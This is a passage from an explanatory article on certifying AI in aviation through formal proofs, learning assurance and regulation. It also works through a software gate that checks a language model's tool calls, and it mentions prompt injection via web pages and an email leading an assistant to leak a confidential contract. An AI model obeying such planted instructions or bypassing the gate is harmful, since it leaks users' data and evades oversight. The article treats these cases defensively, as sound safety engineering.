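| Remaining tests | Integration, and attempts to get round the checks | Independent test data, and runs on the real computer | Almost all the evidence |

### A permission check, worked through

Suppose a company connects a language model to tools that read files, send emails and delete customer records. The model outputs a request as text, and an ordinary program, the gate, decides whether to run it. The company wants to claim that no tool call runs without an authorisation check.

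Code that performs the check and ignores the answer would satisfy that sentence. The requirement therefore has to mention approval, and the approval has to be for the same call. Let e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on be the events in the order they happen. The property is:

if eᵢ = run(n, c), then eⱼ = approve(n, c) for some j < i, and no other event runs n.

c stands for the user, the tool and the arguments, such as the name of the file to delete. The gate gives each request a new serial number, n. Without this number, one approval to send an email would also cover a thousand copies of that email.

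A gate that refused every request would satisfy the property too, so the company needs a second requirement that permitted calls do run.

The central part of the gate could be this short:

```c
c = copy(request);
if (!allowed(policy, c))
    return REFUSED;
execute(c);
return DONE;
```

The program reaches `execute` only if `allowed` has returned true for the same c, which a proof tool should have little difficulty proving. Without the first line, the code would read the request twice, once to check it and once to run it, and the arguments might change in between. Airbus found the same kind of mistake in the flight control program that read PM1 twice.

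In this proof, the language model is only the source of `request`, which can be any text. That is a conservative representation of every language model because it includes every possible output. The proof therefore still holds if the company switches to another model, or if an attacker hides instructions in a web page that the model reads. However, it can't establish anything that depends on the model behaving well, because it assumes nothing about the model.

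Several other assumptions remain:

| Assumption | How the company could check it | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Every route to a tool passes through the gate | Analyse the program's data flow and test the sandbox | A tool also accepts requests over the network |
| The request carries the right user's identity | Verify the login system separately | Somebody has stolen a password |
| The policy is what the company wants | Review the rules | One rule lets all staff delete records |
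| Each tool does only what its description covers | Review and test the tool | A tool that runs scripts can do almost anything |
| The deployed gate behaves like its source code | Use a verified compiler, or test the compiled program | The company deploys an old version |

The fourth assumption is easy to underestimate. If the policy lets a coding agent run any script, one approval may be enough for the agent to read, change and delete every file in the sandbox, so the property protects very little even though it still holds.

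Forty tools and 25 types of user make 1,000 combinations, even without counting the arguments. The proof covers all of them, so the company could drop most unit tests of the gate's logic. It would still have to run the whole system and confirm that each tool rejects requests that bypass the gate. It would also have to test what happens when the policy database is unavailable, and let specialists try to break out of the sandbox.

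An authorised call can still be a bad idea. For example, an email might tell the assistant to forward a confidential contract to an outsider. The gate would approve the call because the user is allowed to send email, and the contract would leak without violating the property. The company could add a rule against sending confidential files to outside addresses, which a program can check if the files are reliably labelled. A rule against sending bad advice is much harder to write as a formula.

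The gate, like a single C function, is small enough for the four activities that replace structural coverage. Credit doesn't carry over automatically, because a company selling an office assistant usually has no certification authority to grant it and no agreed list of objectives.

### Why trained weights have no useful low-level requirements

A neural network consists of many units. Each multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and usually applies a simple function, such as replacing negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples.

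An engineer designing a conventional fuel estimator might write the low-level requirement "look up the volume for this probe height and pitch angle". A reviewer could compare that requirement with the shape of the tank, but could not do the same with the corresponding detail in the network, which might be a weight of 0.4172.

An applicant could treat each of a model's weights as a low-level requirement, such as "multiply the third input by 0.4172." A programmer could code this, and a tool could prove the code correct. But no reviewer could explain why the number is 0.4172 or tell whether 0.4170 would be a mistake. The weights therefore cannot be traced to the high-level requirement, even though the code can be verified against the weights.

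The joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee writing aviation's standard for machine learning describes the same gap in its slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It explains that a machine develops the low-level design, which people can't trace directly to what the function needs to do.

Structural coverage fails for a related reason. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's units to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage. The code that runs a network is mostly a few loops of multiplications and additions, and the same lines run whether the weights are good or random. Engineers therefore have no coverage gaps to investigate.

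A company cannot trace an AI system's weights to a requirement, even if it removes all randomness from the system, and this is a bigger obstacle than the randomness itself. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, argues that aviation's requirements break down for AI systems because their behaviour is non-deterministic. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the outputs of learned systems are neither random nor unpredictable. Their account is the better one for the networks that aviation is considering, which have fixed weights. A language model may pick its words partly at random, but a proof can still cover every possible outcome, as Airbus's proofs do for the values its stubs return.

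### What learning assurance puts in their place

EASA's approach, which it called learning assurance, moved much of the assurance work from the design to the data. Aviation Today (2021) quotes EASA's view that the main challenge is to guarantee that training on samples will "generalize with an adequate performance on unseen operational data". Learning assurance means planned, systematic work to show that a team has found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance and copes with new and disturbed inputs.

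Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with design down the left side and verification up the right. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and training, which makes a W. Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, describes the steps.

The applicant still begins with requirements for the component, covering safety, function, security and interfaces. The applicant then defines the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the component has to work. For the fuel estimator, this might be bank angles up to 30 degrees either way, certain pitch angles and temperatures, and two types of fuel. Experts on the aircraft system and on the network review these ranges and how they depend on each other.

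The applicant then writes requirements for the data, including its origin, accuracy, labelling and completeness. The team divides the data into three separate sets: a training set to adjust the weights, a validation set to choose between versions of the network, and a test set to measure the final version. If readings from the same flight appeared in both the training and test sets, the network could do well on the test by reproducing training examples. EASA would allow some overlap for less critical functions.

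This process can also produce derived requirements, which the applicant has to validate and pass to the safety assessment.

EASA also wants evidence that the operational design domain has no gaps. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one method, which is to divide the domain into cells and count the examples in each. An empty cell, such as steep banks with very cold fuel, is the nearest equivalent to a branch that no test has reached. But the number of cells grows quickly as parameters are added. With ten ranges each, four parameters give 10,000 cells and eight give 100 million. Camera images make the problem far worse because they have a huge number of possible pixel values.

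A full cell doesn't show that the network is right everywhere inside it, so the applicant also has to estimate how well the results generalise. Suppose the estimator is within 20 kg of the true quantity in all of 3,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, but only if the tests resemble real flights.

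Learning assurance relies on measured failure rates, which DO-178C avoids using. To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a billion, a team would need about three billion independent tests without a failure. The method is therefore more suitable for functions whose failure would do limited harm.

### What a proof can show about a small network

A proof can cover all the inputs in a range, including those between the test examples. Consider a toy network with one input x between 0 and 3. Its output y is the estimated fuel, in tonnes, in a tank that holds one tonne:

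y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

The requirement is that y never exceeds 1. An analysis that tracks only ranges puts the first term between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so it bounds y between −2 and 3. This bound is sound but too imprecise to prove the requirement.

Splitting the problem into two cases shows that the requirement holds. If x is at most 1, the second term is 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is more than 1, y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

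Each unit of this kind can double the number of cases. 300 units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a practical tool has to avoid examining most of them. Reluplex, a solver designed for neural networks, does this by splitting a unit into cases only when necessary. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), researchers used it to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps uncrewed aircraft avoid collisions. These are among the best-known proofs about networks meant for aircraft. They show that the method can work on real designs with few inputs, but not that it would work on a network that reads camera images.

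EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises a project with Collins Aerospace, completed in April 2023, on a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. The estimates support maintenance on the ground. The team used formal methods and statistics to check the quality of the data, the network's stability and robustness, and whether the network behaved as intended. The team concluded that the tools needed further development before they could handle large networks.

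Stability is a natural property to prove because it needs no knowledge of the right answer. For the fuel estimator f, it could be:

if every probe signal in x′ is within 1% of the signal in x, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ 5 kg.

However, a network that always answered 3,000 kg would satisfy this. A stability property can hold for a useless program, just as a contract whose postcondition is "true" can, so the applicant also needs evidence of accuracy.

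Accuracy is harder to formalise because "within 20 kg of the true quantity" refers to the fuel in the tank, which is not one of the network's inputs. To prove that the network is this accurate, engineers would need a mathematical model of the tank that predicts what the probes read for each quantity, angle and temperature. They could probably build one, since they know the tank's shape, but they would have to show that it allows for sloshing fuel and worn probes. If such a model were complete and easy to calculate with, the company might not need a network.

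Sometimes ordinary software can supply the guarantee instead. Two lines of code after the network can replace any estimate above one tonne with one tonne and any below zero with zero. An engineer can prove those lines correct without analysing the network. This works for limits that a simple program can check, but it won't catch an estimate of 900 kg when the tank holds 100 kg, because both values are possible. EASA's concept paper also calls for monitoring whether the inputs stay within the operational design domain, which another simple program could do for angles and temperatures.

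### From the trained network to the aircraft

Engineers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it for the aircraft's computer. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) explains that the conversion can introduce small changes, for example when a tool reduces the precision of the weights to suit a specialized chip. The draft aviation standard's main objective for this step is semantics preservation, which means the network on the aircraft has to behave like the trained one.

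Showing that a property proved for a neural network still holds after the network is converted is the closest counterpart to property preservation in DO-333. If engineers prove a limit on how much conversion changes the output for any permitted input, the property still holds as long as the original proof left a large enough margin to cover that change. Rounding errors can be handled the same way. Comparing the original and converted networks on sample inputs would give weaker evidence, because an input between the samples might produce a larger difference.

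In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and Onera (2025) separate the trained model from an unambiguous description of it, which serves as the reference for the implementation. From that description onwards, DO-178C works much as usual, because programmers have something exact to implement even though nobody can explain the individual weights. The team applied the idea to several industrial cases.

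Part of DO-333 is therefore useful for the code that runs the trained network. A proof could show that this code multiplies the right numbers in the right order, never reads outside an array and finishes in time. Its execution time may be easier to bound than that of conventional code, because many networks perform the same operations for every input.

### What the authorities accept in late 2026

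No aviation authority has a finished standard for learned components. A joint SAE and EUROCAE committee is still working on ARP6983, called ED-324 in Europe. The first ballot on it produced about 1,800 comments, and the planned publication date of June 2026 has passed. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer, and only networks that stop learning before they enter service. It will apply up to Level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee had not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B, and that EASA will also initially accept no learned components at those levels. Airbus, by contrast, has earned credit for proofs in some of its most critical software.

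In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) announced a three-month consultation, but *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it closed in March. As of September 2026, EASA had not published its responses to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

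The AI Act regulates some products directly, but for aircraft it requires the European Commission to take the Act's rules for high-risk systems into account when writing aviation rules. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation and left the existing aviation authorities in charge.

In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It goes beyond supervised learning by adding reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. It also covers advanced automation, where a person may be absent during the operation. Symbolic AI may suit DO-333 better than neural networks because a reviewer can read a rule and ask which requirement it serves.

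The FAA has started from individual projects. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the first approvals will focus on the first kind, in less critical functions. Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance says UAS could help shape policy* reports that the FAA believed aviation lacked a method for assuring the safety of AI.

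Collins Aerospace has already reached an agreement with the FAA on a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved a paper setting out how this evidence could show compliance. The function is at Level D, where DO-178C requires no structural coverage, so the agreement didn't have to address how structural coverage applies to trained weights, which is one of the hardest questions about them. The published account doesn't mention a formal proof.

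The FAA has also criticised the draft standard for concentrating on how a team develops a network rather than on the finished product. It wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error, confidence level and the sensitivity of the output to small changes in the input. A stability proof would be direct evidence about sensitivity, so formal methods could help answer this criticism. So far, formal analysis of networks is only one of the methods that EASA is exploring, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues.

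Other bodies are similarly cautious. A draft ISO/IEC standard includes formal methods among the ways to verify AI systems, but treats them as a complement to traditional testing, not a replacement. The US report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) still described uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

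### The dispute over proofs for general-purpose AI

Some researchers want proofs about systems much more capable than a fuel estimator. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, as far as the world model is correct.

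These parts correspond closely to DO-333's conservative model, formal requirement and sound analysis. The proposal also accepts weaker results than a complete proof, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. The verifier could check each plan that an AI system produces before anyone carries it out, so it wouldn't necessarily have to analyse billions of weights. The gate for tool calls is a very simple example of such a check.

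Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues against relying on formal verification for AI safety. A proof gives certainty about symbols, and its conclusions about the physical world are only as good as the model that connects the two. The paper argues that for the most serious threats, such as AI-designed diseases, nobody has a detailed and accurate enough model of human biology, and that AI is unlikely to supply one soon.

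Nora Ammann, who had worked on the original proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a useful guarantee doesn't need a model of the whole world. She says the guarantee can apply to an AI system with a limited task, and the model can represent what its builders don't know.

The two sides disagree more about a system that advises millions of people than about one that controls a fuel pump. Suppose an assistant must never give medical advice that harms the reader. A formal version of this requirement needs definitions of advice and harm, and a world model that predicts what each reader will do and how their body will respond. A conservative model would have to allow for almost any reaction, including a reader misunderstanding a correct answer. Almost every answer could then lead to harm in the model, so only an assistant that said nothing would pass.

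Avionics gives some support to both sides. Airbus has proved thousands of functions correct without modelling the whole aircraft, which shows how much a company can gain from narrow guarantees. But those proofs start from requirements that other engineers have already judged to be safe, and take sensor ranges from data sheets. DO-333 does not require a proof that the aircraft is safe. The proposal for guaranteed safe AI goes further by including effects on the outside world in the proof.

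AI-written proofs have weakened the objection that people would take too long to write proofs about capable AI systems. They don't resolve Dickson's objection about the model and the specification, because even a longer proof based on a wrong model of human biology applies only to that model.

Zietsman's paper of June 2026 suggests applying aviation's rules to the documents that instruct an AI system, such as the standing instructions a company gives a language model. Each claim in such a document would need a way to check it, and the document would state when it needs a new review. This is practical because the document stays fixed while people examine it. However, Zietsman promotes a framework for scoring these documents, and a well-written instruction is not evidence that a model will follow it. An instruction such as "Never delete a record without permission" is guaranteed only when something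 like the gate enforces it.

A formal proof could support one part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. To support the claim that an assistant can't delete customer records without approval, a company could offer a proof about the software gate that enforces approval, the results of attempts to bypass the gate, and a signed review of the approval policy. No AI developer appears to have published a safety case for a general-purpose model in which a machine-checked proof about the model itself supports a main claim.
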